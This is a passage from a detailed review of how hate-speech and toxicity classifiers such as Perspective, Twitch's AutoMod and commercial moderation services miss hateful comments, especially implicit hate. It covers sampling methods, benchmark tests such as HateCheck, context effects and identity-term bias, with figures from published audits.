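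Two classifiers tested on the same comments should be compared on the comments where they disagree. Suppose the first catches 48 of 96 threats and the second catches 56, including 12 that the first missed, but the second misses 4 that the first caught. Two equally good classifiers would split those 16 disagreements at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the second classifier is better.

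Splitting the results by group makes the samples smaller still. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) uses a test set of 20,000 Civil Comments comments, of which it counts 247 as about Muslims, 146 as about Black people, 129 as about gay and lesbian people and 83 as about Jewish people. These counts include harmless comments. If 28% of the 129 are toxic, as in the full collection, recall for attacks on gay and lesbian people is based on about 37 comments and has a margin of error of 16 points. The paper counts each comment only towards the first identity the comment mentions. It also leaves out groups with fewer than 50 comments, such as Hindus and atheists, so it doesn't report how often the classifier misses toxic comments about them.

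Some labels have too few examples for recall to be measured usefully. According to notes in the Community Data Science script, only eight of the 448,000 comments from Civil Comments are severely toxic. The margins of error also account only for sampling error, not for hateful comments that annotators labelled harmless.

### Finding misses among unflagged comments

A site that wants to know its own miss rate can't rely on someone else's test set, because its users write different comments. The site can easily estimate precision by having people check a sample of flagged comments, but to estimate recall it also needs to know how many hateful comments the classifier didn't flag.

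*The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025), a study of comments on the programming site GitHub, shows why recall, the share of toxic comments a classifier catches, is hard to measure. Its classifier, ToxiCR, flagged about 756,000 comments, or 0.74% of the total. Two raters checked 600 of these and judged 532 to be toxic, so about 670,000 of the flagged comments were probably toxic. The researchers measured recall on a separate collection of sentences from locked GitHub discussions, most of them uncivil, and ToxiCR caught 87%. But that figure doesn't show how many toxic comments ToxiCR missed among the other 101 million. Recall on the full set would be 87% if one in 1,000 of those were toxic, but only 40% if one in 100 were.

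The direct way to estimate how many hateful comments a classifier misses is to have people label a random sample of unflagged comments, then multiply the hateful share by the total number of unflagged comments. Wei and colleagues aim to estimate that share to within 20% of its true value. With their keyword filter, 4.1% of unflagged comments were toxic, so this precision takes about 2,250 labels and puts recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. If only one unflagged comment in 1,000 were toxic, the same precision would take about 96,000 labels.

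Stratified sampling uses the classifier's scores to reduce this work. Annotators label a random sample from each score range, and the site adds up the estimated number of hateful comments in each. The invented site with 100,000 comments caught 185 hateful comments at a threshold of 0.50 and missed 515. With 2,000 labels to spend, the most efficient split would be roughly this:

| Score | Unflagged comments | Hateful among them | Comments to label |
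|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 to 0.50 | 349 | 118 | 70 |
| 0.09 to 0.23 | 813 | 117 | 120 |
| 0.02 to 0.09 | 3,562 | 147 | 300 |
| Below 0.02 | 95,025 | 133 | 1,510 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 would estimate the number of misses with a margin of about ±313, so recall could be anywhere from 18% to 48%. The stratified sample reduces the margin to about ±206 and narrows the recall range to 20% to 37%. A simple random sample would need more than twice as many labels to match that precision.

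In practice, nobody knows the third column beforehand, so Wei and colleagues recommend first labelling a small pilot sample from each range and using it to divide the remaining labelling among the ranges. They also recommend ranges that contain equal numbers of comments. In their simulations on Civil Comments, the best versions of the method saved up to half the labels. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the result, because people still judge every sampled comment.

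How much stratifying by score helps depends on the scores of the missed comments. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tried the method on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, and the spread of its recall estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014. But that classifier had a recall of 95% and gave most wage paragraphs scores above 0.9. Coded hate often scores near zero, where stratifying helps least. In the example, the 1,510 comments sampled from the lowest range would include about two hateful ones on average, and none 12% of the time. If the sample had none, the hateful share could still be as high as 3/1,510 by a common rule of thumb, or about 190 comments in that range.

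A further refinement gives each comment its own chance of selection. A hateful comment with a 1% chance of selection then counts as 100 in the estimate. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) found that such methods reached a good estimate of F1 faster than random or stratified sampling on five of six datasets. However, a single hateful comment that had a very small chance of selection can change the whole estimate.

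### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own test comments for *HateCheck* to find out what kinds of comment a classifier misses, because large samples are expensive and don't show this. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that work on online hate, most of whom had been targets themselves. They used this to draw up 29 tests, each for one kind of expression. Eighteen contain hateful sentences, such as direct threats, slurs and hate with altered spelling. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which resembles "I hate immigrants".

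Most of the sentences come from templates with a gap for the group's name, which the team filled with each of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A difference between groups therefore can't come from one group's sentences being harder. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the team removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. That left 3,728 sentences.

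In December 2020, Perspective's identity-attack score, with a threshold of 0.5, flagged every direct threat but only 66% of the hateful sentences with slurs and 68% of those with digits or symbols in place of letters. It flagged 89.5% of all the hateful cases but also 52% of the harmless ones, including nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die". Some of its success on hateful cases may come from a tendency to flag any sentence that mentions a group alongside a violent or insulting word.

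HateCheck can also expose gaps that don't show up in an ordinary test. A BERT model had a respectable macro-F1 of 70.8% on tweets from the collection it was trained on. On HateCheck's template sentences, its accuracy was about 69% to 74% for six of the groups but only 35% for women. These accuracy figures include harmless sentences, so they aren't miss rates.

Failing a test proves that a classifier has a specific weakness, but Röttger and colleagues say that passing shows only the absence of that weakness, and that developers still need to test on real hate speech. The tests use sentences that average nine words, without surrounding conversation, and leave out humour and other cases on which people disagree. Even the test for implicit hate uses sentences such as one saying that a named group belongs in a zoo, so a classifier could pass it and still miss hate that never names its target.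 Hartmann and colleagues cite later research in which Perspective detected hate speech very poorly in real-world settings.

The number of cases also makes the tests look more precise than they are. A test with 140 cases typically repeats 20 sentences for seven groups, so a classifier that misses two of those sentences for every group loses ten points.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten more languages, with 27 tests for most of them and 25 for Mandarin. It drops the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents.

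### Scores that change without notice

A measured miss rate applies only to the version of the classifier that produced it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023, more than two years after the first scoring. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen by almost half. The scores for threats and severe toxicity had shifted most, with threat scores shifting about twice as much as toxicity scores.

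The texts were identical, so the change in scores came from Jigsaw's updates. Lower scores could mean fewer false positives, more misses or both, and only human labels can show which. If one study measured a recall of 60% in 2020 and another, using different comments, measured 45% in 2023, nobody could tell from those two numbers whether hateful comments had become subtler or Perspective had started scoring the same comments lower.

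Updates can also change how systems rank. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public comparison that used Perspective to measure toxicity. Only 13 models' results changed, but 24 moved in the ranking, and one rose from 35th to 23rd. HELM had added models over several months and kept each one's original score, so it was comparing scores from different versions of Perspective.

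They recommend that researchers publish the texts and the date of scoring, and rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones. In a continuing comparison, researchers should also rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if those results change. OpenAI's moderation service can pose the same problem as Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that customers call it by a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change.

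Researchers can avoid silent updates by downloading a free model, but only if they all use the same copy. Hanu warns that the Detoxify models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, give different results from those in Detoxify's own software library.

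## Why hateful comments without slurs get through

Most of HateCheck's hateful sentences name a group and say something openly hostile about it. Implicit hate uses stereotypes, insinuation or coded references, without slurs or profanity. *Activating the Annotator* (2026), a study of how people label such posts, describes the hardest cases, which read like a policy concern, a remark about culture or a factual claim. A reader who doesn't know the background would not flag them at first sight.

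*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) notes that current models detect explicit hate fairly well but are much worse at detecting veiled hostility. Much of the difference comes from the comments the models are trained on.

### How insults become the main evidence

Most toxic comments in the training data contain an obvious insult. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) used 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments in which annotators had marked the toxic words. Only 528 of them had no marked words. Forms of "stupid" and "idiot" made up more than half of the marks on the 20 most common words, and none of the 20 names a race, religion or sexual orientation. "Racist" is on the list, probably because commenters often accuse one another of racism.

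An insult also limits what a model learns from the rest of a comment, because each training correction is proportional to the gap between the comment's label and the model's score. For example, the invented comment "Since those families moved in, the street needs pest control", written about immigrants, might be labeled 1 for toxic. If it ends with "idiots", a model that has already learned that word might score it 0.95, leaving a gap of 0.05. Without "idiots", the model might score it 0.10, leaving a gap of 0.90 and making the correction 18 times as strong. The model would therefore learn what "pest control" means here mainly from comments without an insult. But the data contains few such comments, and annotators often label them harmless, which lowers their scores further.

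Xiang and colleagues built this reliance on words into their model, which scores a comment by its most toxic word. The design raised BERT's macro-F1 from 81% to 89%. However, the toxic comments in their test all had toxicity above 0.8, meaning nearly all the annotators agreed on them, so the test probably included little implicit hate. The team acknowledges that sarcasm and metaphor often contain no toxic word. One comment their model missed says that the political left lacks the mental capacity to reason.

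Classifiers can treat even the word "you" as evidence of toxicity. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found that Detoxify flagged 2.6% of harmless news comments without a "you" and 8.4% of those with four or more. For Claude Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, the shares were 12% and 51%. When Yue changed "you" to "they" in a sample of toxic comments, the share Haiku flagged fell from 74% to 65%. Generalisations about a group usually use "they" rather than "you", so they also lack this cue.

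### Stereotypes, dehumanising claims, sarcasm and codes

People often express stereotypes in words such as "crime", "benefits" and "culture", which appear in so many harmless comments about policy that they are weak evidence of hate. Classifiers can recognise a blunt stereotype, as Detoxify did with the sentence calling women less smart than men. That sentence probably resembles insults in the training data because it names the group and disparages its members directly. The same belief would be much harder to recognise if someone presented it as a worry about falling standards.

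A dehumanising claim can attack people using words that are each harmless on their own. The phrase "pest control" is harmless in a complaint about rats but hateful when it refers to getting rid of a family. A Transformer can represent that difference, but it needs labelled examples to learn that it matters.

Sarcasm can lead a model to classify a hateful comment as harmless. A sarcastic welcome to new neighbours may contain only friendly words, which mostly appear in harmless comments. Van Aken and colleagues found sarcastic comments among the misses in their error analysis.

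Coded references, such as the remark about the "tribe" and the bank, depend on knowledge outside the comment. A model can learn that knowledge from labelled comments or from the text used to pretrain it. But annotators miss many codes, and a code that spreads after training can't be in the data.

### ToxiGen and the Implicit Hate Corpus

Two datasets supply much of the implicit hate in recent audits. ToxiGen has about 274,000 hateful and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. GPT-3, an early large language model, generated them from hand-picked examples of each kind. The Implicit Hate Corpus has about 6,000 implicitly hateful posts that people wrote on Twitter, collected from hate communities and their followers. It also includes each post's target and implied meaning.

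Machine-written text lets researchers test classifiers on thousands of sentences without profanity about many groups. If a classifier misses most of them, it has trouble with that kind of sentence. But researchers can't use that miss rate to estimate the rate on a real website, because GPT-3's sentences don't show how often people write this way or which coded terms they currently use.

The labels are also less certain than those on text that people have judged. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 2,520 ToxiGen posts about eight groups rated by both members and non-members of the group each post was about. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of the posts in the finished dataset, which also includes versions with added conversation. When they disagreed, it was more often the non-members who saw harm, except on posts about Asians, where it was more often the members.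 Some posts are hard to judge because they don't name the group. One that is filed under Asians in ToxiGen says only that it would be best to keep "them" from coming here in the first place.

Members of the targeted groups judged 40% of the posts toxic, so a program that labeled every post harmless would be right about 60% of the time. Perspective was right 58.6% of the time and OpenAI's moderation service 63.6%.

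### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a moderation tool used by Twitch, a large live-streaming site where viewers comment in a chat beside the video. AutoMod uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages, and each streamer chooses how strict it should be. Four of its filters cover discrimination: one for disability, one for misogyny, one for sex, sexuality and gender, and one for race, ethnicity and religion.

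Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team tested over 107,000 comments from four datasets in private channels, so that no one else would see them. One program posted the comments, another recorded those that appeared in the chat, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back and the reason given. Twitch kept banning the test accounts, so the team had to create 30.

With all four filters at the strictest setting, the results were:

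| Dataset | Origin of the messages | Hateful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate | Trained annotators trying to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | Twitter posts | 6% | 3% |
| All four | | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod flagged 6.8% of the hateful messages in the two implicit-hate datasets combined. On DynaHate, it flagged hateful and harmless messages equally often, which is no better than chance. The overall figure of 22% depends heavily on DynaHate, which accounted for about three-quarters of the hateful messages AutoMod caught, judging by the datasets' approximate sizes.

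The result for ToxiGen is striking because Shukla and colleagues used only hateful sentences that a RoBERTa model had scored between 0.8 and 1, so the wording was enough for at least one classifier to detect the hate. This selection also means that a classifier rather than a person confirmed the labels.

Making AutoMod's filter stricter does little to protect a streamer's viewers from implicit hate. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.3% of hateful messages at its lowest active level and 6.4% at its highest.

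#### The evidence that AutoMod relies on slurs

Shukla and colleagues asked a language model to look for swear words in the hateful messages that AutoMod had missed, and it found none in 89.8% of them. The check covered three of the four datasets and excluded the Implicit Hate Corpus. The share is high partly because many of the messages came from ToxiGen, which mostly avoids profanity. A message without swear words can still be openly hateful, as in "I hate immigrants".

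In a small but more direct test, the team took 110 offensive messages that contained no slurs and that Twitch had missed, and replaced the ordinary name of the targeted group with a slur for the same group. Twitch then blocked all 110. Nothing else in the messages had changed, so the slurs triggered the blocks.

It is less clear which part of Twitch's system reacted to the slurs. During the audit, some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most of these contained particular slurs, and the team suspects that a separate filter removes such messages before they reach AutoMod. This filter may have blocked some of the 110 altered messages, in which case the experiment partly tested a list of banned words.

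The team also tested each filter alone on the hate it is meant to catch, using the three datasets that record the target:

| Filter | Hateful messages caught | Removed before AutoMod |
|---|---|---|
| Disability | 10.6% | 6.1% |
| Race, ethnicity and religion | 12.3% | 22.0% |
| Sex, sexuality and gender | 17.5% | 54.8% |
| Misogyny | 19.0% | 1.5% |

The paper's introduction names race, ethnicity and religion as the least flagged category, but the disability filter caught even less. The last column makes sense only as a share of the messages caught, because early removals seem to count as catches. On that reading, AutoMod itself caught only about 10% of the racial, ethnic and religious hate that reached it, and about 9% of the hate about sex, sexuality and gender.

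A list of banned words also gives less protection to groups whose attackers rarely use the listed slurs. With the race filter off, early removal accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black messages that Twitch caught in two of the datasets, compared with 8.6% of the anti-Muslim messages and 6.1% of the antisemitic ones.

Classifiers differ in how much they depend on slurs. On HateCheck, Perspective's identity-attack score did worse on hateful sentences with slurs than on hateful sentences overall. Altered spelling can also lower a classifier's scores. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose detectors did worse than purpose-built ones in gaming communities where such wording is common.

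#### Harmless messages and the limits of the audit

Twitch's rules allow sensitive words when the writer clearly means them in an empowering way. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o write positive, educational or neutral sentences using 20 sensitive phrases. One sentence said that all LGBTQ people should live freely. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. These rates don't apply to ordinary chat, because the phrases were chosen for being sensitive. In the main test, AutoMod flagged 16% of harmless messages. Nearly 73% of the harmless messages it flagged in the DynaHate dataset contained profanity.

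Some of the main test's labels are debatable too. A message from the Social Bias Inference Corpus counted as hateful only if every annotator had called it offensive, and as harmless if even one had not. Some of the messages counted as false positives may therefore be hateful. Relaxing this rule lowered AutoMod's recall further.

None of the datasets is a sample of Twitch chat, so the 22% figure doesn't measure the share of hate that AutoMod catches on a normal day. The team tested only English text and left out an optional feature that learns from a channel's moderators. Still, Hartmann and colleagues found similar weaknesses in commercial moderation services. Language models given Twitch's rules did better than AutoMod on a sample of the same messages.

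### What the earlier comment changes

AutoMod appears to evaluate each message separately. Shukla and colleagues sent 100 hateful messages, and AutoMod blocked 35. When they mixed in 100 harmless messages, it blocked the same 35. This test is weak because the added messages weren't part of a real conversation, but changing the order of messages also never changed a decision.

A classifier that judges each message alone can miss an attack that depends on earlier messages. In *Graphically Speaking*, Nouri, Cointet and Clavel (2025) give the example of a Reddit comment that reads only "No u". Annotators labelled it abusive because it belongs to a chain of replies that began with a homophobic insult three comments earlier.

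In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure how often context changes whether a comment is judged toxic. They gave 250 Wikipedia comments to two groups of annotators, and only one group saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), with nine becoming toxic in context and four becoming harmless, so the toxic share rose from 4.4% to 6.4%. In a larger experiment, annotators labelled 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of a separate 10,000 toxic with it.

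Later studies found the opposite. Nouri and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Menini and colleagues in which annotators relabelled 8,000 tweets with the earlier messages shown, and the share labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%. Yue compares two sets of labels for nearly 10,000 replies from Civil Comments. The original annotators, who saw each reply alone, called 7.2% toxic, while others who also saw the comment being answered called 1.2% toxic.

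Part of the disagreement may come from how many comments looked toxic to begin with. In the small Wikipedia experiment, context reversed 4 of the 11 toxic labels but only 9 of the 239 harmless ones. At the same rates, context would lower the share of tweets labeled abusive from 18% to about 15%. These rates can't explain the drop on Civil Comments, where they would produce a slight rise. Different annotators made the two sets of Civil Comments labels, so context may not be responsible for the whole drop. These experiments also measured toxicity or abuse in general, and context could affect hate against groups differently.

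#### Showing the conversation to a model

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no evidence that context improved toxicity classifiers, even if it changes how people read a comment. They trained several kinds of model with and without the parent comment. They suspected that too few comments in their data depended on context for the models to learn from.

Nouri and colleagues had better data for this question, with about 25,000 Reddit comments whose annotators had read the whole preceding thread and noted when it was critical to their decision. The thread was critical for about a third of the abusive comments. A BERT model that saw only the comment was right on 70.7% of the context-dependent comments, compared with 81.7% of those that could be judged alone. Nearly all the context-dependent comments were abusive, so the model missed about 29% of them.

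Adding the earlier comments as one long text made almost no difference, with 70.8% correct. The team then built a model that passes information along the links between replies to learn which earlier comments matter. It was right on 74.1% of the context-dependent comments. But it also improved by 2.5 percentage points on comments that didn't need context, so only part of the gain may come from using the conversation.

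*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports large improvements from adding features of the parent tweet, but the labels make the result hard to interpret. Perspective labelled the replies, and people checked some of its decisions. Perspective scores each text alone, so the parent tweet couldn't have influenced its labels. The added features probably helped the models predict which tweets attract openly abusive replies, which is a different task from recognising a reply whose hostility depends on the parent tweet.

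Suvarna and colleagues tested the effect of context by having GPT-4o write a comment before and after each ToxiGen post. With context added, annotators tended to judge harmless posts about Muslims, Black people and women as toxic, while for the other groups context more often made toxic posts seem harmless. Perspective was 57.3% accurate on the posts with context and 58.6% accurate on the full test set, while OpenAI's service scored 61.1% and 63.6%. These conversations were artificial, but both services also did badly on Counter-Context, a set of hate speech labelled in context, where Perspective's F1 was 20.5% and OpenAI's was 14.7%.

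Showing some models a toxic parent comment, rather than a civil one, seems to make them less likely to flag a toxic reply. Without the parent comment, Haiku flagged 68% of toxic replies to toxic comments and 65% of toxic replies to civil ones. When Yue showed it the parent comment, it flagged 69% and 73%. Qwen, a smaller model, flagged 17% and 27% when shown the parent comment. If the same happens with hate speech, these models would miss more of it in threads where people are already attacking a group.

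## How identity words distort detection across targeted groups

Classifiers also react to identity terms, which are neutral words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Black" that name a group. A classifier that relies on these words tends to flag harmless comments that contain them and miss attacks that don't.

### How "gay" became evidence of toxicity

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem in one of Jigsaw's own models, a network trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The team listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall. The last column below is calculated from those frequencies, assuming that 9.6% of all comments are toxic, as in the team's test set. Its values are approximate because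 the paper rounds the frequencies.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments with the term that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

If the only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", 0.58 would be the right score. To do better, a model has to learn from harmless comments containing the word, and by these figures the training data had only about 270 of them. Short harmless comments such as "I am a gay man" were even harder to score correctly, because toxic comments also tend to be short.

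The same figures show why an attack that never names its target is harder to catch. "Gay" was about 13 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. If a model treats each word as a separate clue, adding "gay" multiplies the odds of toxicity by about 13. Suppose the model gives a hostile comment about gay people a 20% chance of being toxic based on its other words. Adding "gay" raises the chance to about 76%, and a site with a 50% threshold flags the comment. If the writer says "that lot" instead, the chance stays at 20% and the site publishes it.

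Several years later, Perspective was still more likely to give high toxicity scores to text containing the word "gay". *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used it to score passages that a language model had written. "Gay" appeared in 4.1% of the passages scoring above 0.5 but in only 0.7% of all passages. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 passages and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. The word was therefore still useful for detecting toxicity, but too unreliable to base a decision on.

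Newer datasets can also train a model to associate identity words with hate. For their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues collected sentences from HateXplain containing neutral words for marginalised groups. Of these sentences, 85% were hateful, rising to 97% for words referring to Muslims.

### Repairs and their effect on misses

Dixon and colleagues repaired their model by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms to its training data. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the share of toxic comments among those containing the term into line with the share among all comments of similar length. They assumed the passages were non-toxic, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were.

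The team then tested the model on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, such as "I hate all" followed by a group's name. ROC AUC on these sentences rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. Adding the same number of random article passages instead lowered it to 94.6%, so the gain came from the identity terms, not the extra text. On ordinary comments, ROC AUC hardly changed, going from 96.0% to 95.9%. Jigsaw used the same kind of repair in Perspective, and Borkan and colleagues found less bias in the sixth version of its toxicity model than in the first, though some remained.

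Because all of the added passages were harmless, the model learns to treat "gay" as weaker evidence of toxicity, which lowers the scores of attacks as well as friendly sentences. If a repair removed the word's effect entirely, the hostile comment in the example would fall from 76% back to 20%. As scores fall, the model misses more attacks unless it also gets better at using the words around the identity term.

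Reweighting carries a similar risk. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, correct the imbalance by giving some training comments more weight than others, which requires a list of identity terms but no new text. A simple version of the idea takes the share of all comments that have a label and divides it by the share among comments with the same identity term. With the figures for "gay", the weights would be:

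- Harmless comment containing "gay": 0.904 / 0.424 = 2.1
- Toxic comment containing "gay": 0.096 / 0.576 = 0.17

An attack that uses the word would then count about a sixth as much as an ordinary comment, even though attacks on gay people are already scarce in the data. The paper reports that its method reduces the bias without significantly hurting the model's performance on new text. Good overall performance could still hide an increase in missed attacks on one group.

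Other fixes act on the identity words. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes three: hiding the words from the model, adding training comments with the words swapped, and penalising the model when a swap changes its output. *SS-BERT* (2021) describes a related method that limits the importance BERT gives to identity terms, because BERT had focused too much on them and neglected the surrounding words.

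The 2018 paper points out that a model can treat groups alike in this way, giving every version of a sentence the same score, and still be wrong about some versions. Stereotypes are especially difficult because many are about only one group. "Women should get back to the kitchen" is a sexist cliché, but the same sentence about men is merely odd. A model that has to score both alike will either miss the sexist sentence or wrongly flag the one about men.

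Vaidya and colleagues measured both kinds of error. Their network predicts whether a comment is toxic and which of nine identities it mentions, so that it can learn to separate the two. During training, harmless comments that mention an identity count three times. That weighting alone should cause misses, since a comment that mentions an identity and has a 60% chance of being toxic would score only 0.33.

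The network missed fewer toxic comments. On Civil Comments, its recall was 59% and its precision 88%, compared with 55% and 84% for one of the two best ordinary models. Learning to recognise identities, or some other part of the design, apparently offset the effect of the weights.

This is good evidence that a repair can reduce both errors overall, but weaker evidence about attacks on particular groups. Only about 11% of the comments mention one of the identities, so extra misses among them could go unnoticed in the overall results. For comments about gay, Black, Muslim and Jewish people, the network got 3% to 5% better at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. It also gave every toxic template a score of at least 0.80, but those templates were as blunt as "I hate all" followed by a group's name. None of these results show how a repaired model handles coded attacks, where losing the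 evidence of an identity term would harm detection most.

Some tests of bias can't detect misses. Reichert and colleagues compared their repaired model with Perspective on tweets in which members of the US House of Representatives mentioned identities. They assumed that politicians don't post toxic tweets and counted every flagged tweet as a false positive, so a model that never flagged anything would have had a perfect result.

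### The audit of five commercial services

Hartmann and colleagues tested whether commercial services had fixed these problems. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's Natural Language service. When a service returned scores for several relevant categories, they used the highest.

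They used four English datasets and balanced them between hateful and harmless texts. ToxiGen and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) mostly test implicit hate. Civil Comments, which has long comments, and HateXplain, which has short posts, contain more explicit hate. Each cell below shows the share of hateful texts missed, then the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
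|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% |
| Google | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% |
| Microsoft | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% |
| OpenAI | 56.0% / 3.3% (corrected) | 53.4% / 9.0% | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% |
| Perspective | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% |

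In the published paper, OpenAI has a miss rate of 33.2% and a false positive rate of 5.6% on ToxiGen. On balanced data, those rates would mean an accuracy of 80.6%, but the paper reports 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier workshop paper by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, reports a miss rate of 56.0% and a false positive rate of 33.2%, which don't match the 70.3% either.

If the second figure should be 3.32%, the accuracy comes to 70.3% and the F1, averaged over hateful and harmless texts, to 68.1%. Both match the values in the two papers. OpenAI therefore probably missed more than half of ToxiGen's hateful sentences, about as many as Amazon. (HateXplain's accuracies have a smaller problem. They fit a set that is about 59% hateful, not one that is balanced, but this doesn't change the error rates in the table.)

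Google's miss rate of 1.8% on Civil Comments is the lowest in the table, but the service also flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments. On a site with 700 hateful comments among 100,000, these rates would produce about 58,000 false positives and 687 correct flags. A moderator would have to read more than half of all the comments, so the service would save little work.

Results on Civil Comments probably make the other services look better than they are, too. Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, labelled the data, and the workshop paper suggests that Amazon also trained on the data. Hartmann and colleagues kept only comments on which all annotators agreed, which would remove many coded remarks. Perspective's ROC AUC was 97.2% on Civil Comments but 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. The Civil Comments score is in line with the 97% to 99% that Jigsaw reports from its own tests.

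The table describes the services as they were in 2024. OpenAI introduced a new moderation model that September, after the last queries. Microsoft is retiring Azure Content Moderator and directs customers to the newer Azure AI Content Safety. Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

### Which groups had the least protection

The audit covered eight groups. Hartmann and colleagues report that most services often missed hate against disabled people, and that attacks on Asian and Latino people also went undetected more often, especially at Microsoft. They conclude that all five services were particularly weak at detecting implicit hate against LGBTQIA+ people. The paper describes these differences in words, without tabulating miss rates by group.

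It does tabulate pinned ROC AUC, which mixes misses with false positives. The averages below are over the five services.

| Group | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 81% | 80% | 81% |
| Asian people | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| Disabled people | 73% | 77% | – |
| Black people | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Latino people | 72% | 83% | – |
| Jewish people | 71% | 77% | 75% |
| Muslims | 71% | 74% | 78% |
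| LGBTQIA+ people | 67% | 73% | 86% |

LGBTQIA+ people have the lowest average on ToxiGen and Civil Comments and the highest on HateXplain. HateXplain's posts are short and explicit, so a likely reason is that the services detect open abuse of gay and trans people much better than veiled hostility. A ranking of groups from one dataset may therefore not hold on another. Women are the only group with about the same average on all three datasets.

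The low averages for disabled people come mostly from Google, which scored 41% on ToxiGen and 45% on Civil Comments. Without Google, the averages rise to 81% and 85%, among the best for any group. Services could score this well and still often miss hate against disabled people, as reported, if the threshold was too high, but without the miss rates we can't tell how large the gap in protection was. Shukla and colleagues found a clearer failure in Twitch's AutoMod, which on some datasets let through 98% of the hate aimed at people with mental disabilities.

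A classifier can have a low miss rate just because it flags nearly every sentence about a group. ToxiGen had 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400. It therefore missed at most 15 of the hateful sentences, but it also flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

Some of the samples are also small. Civil Comments supplied only 130 comments about Latino people, half of them toxic. A miss rate near 50% measured on the 65 toxic comments would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

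### Changing only the group's name

A classifier's error rates can differ between groups simply because the sentences about some groups are harder to classify. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the identity term, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", and compared the scores. They used 34 word pairs in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain.

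"Gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24 compared with the majority term, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by 0.05. Part of that difference may come from the comparison word, since "straight" has many harmless meanings unrelated to sexuality. Words for Muslims and Jewish people also tended to raise scores, especially in Amazon's service. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased.

For Asian and Latino people, the effect was often reversed. For example, averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36, but "Being Asian is fun" scored 0.21 and "Being Latinx is fun" 0.24, both below the 0.33 for "Being White is fun". Hartmann and colleagues think that the training data contained too few attacks on Asian and Latino people for the services to associate these words with hate. This would also help explain why the services missed attacks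 on these groups more often.

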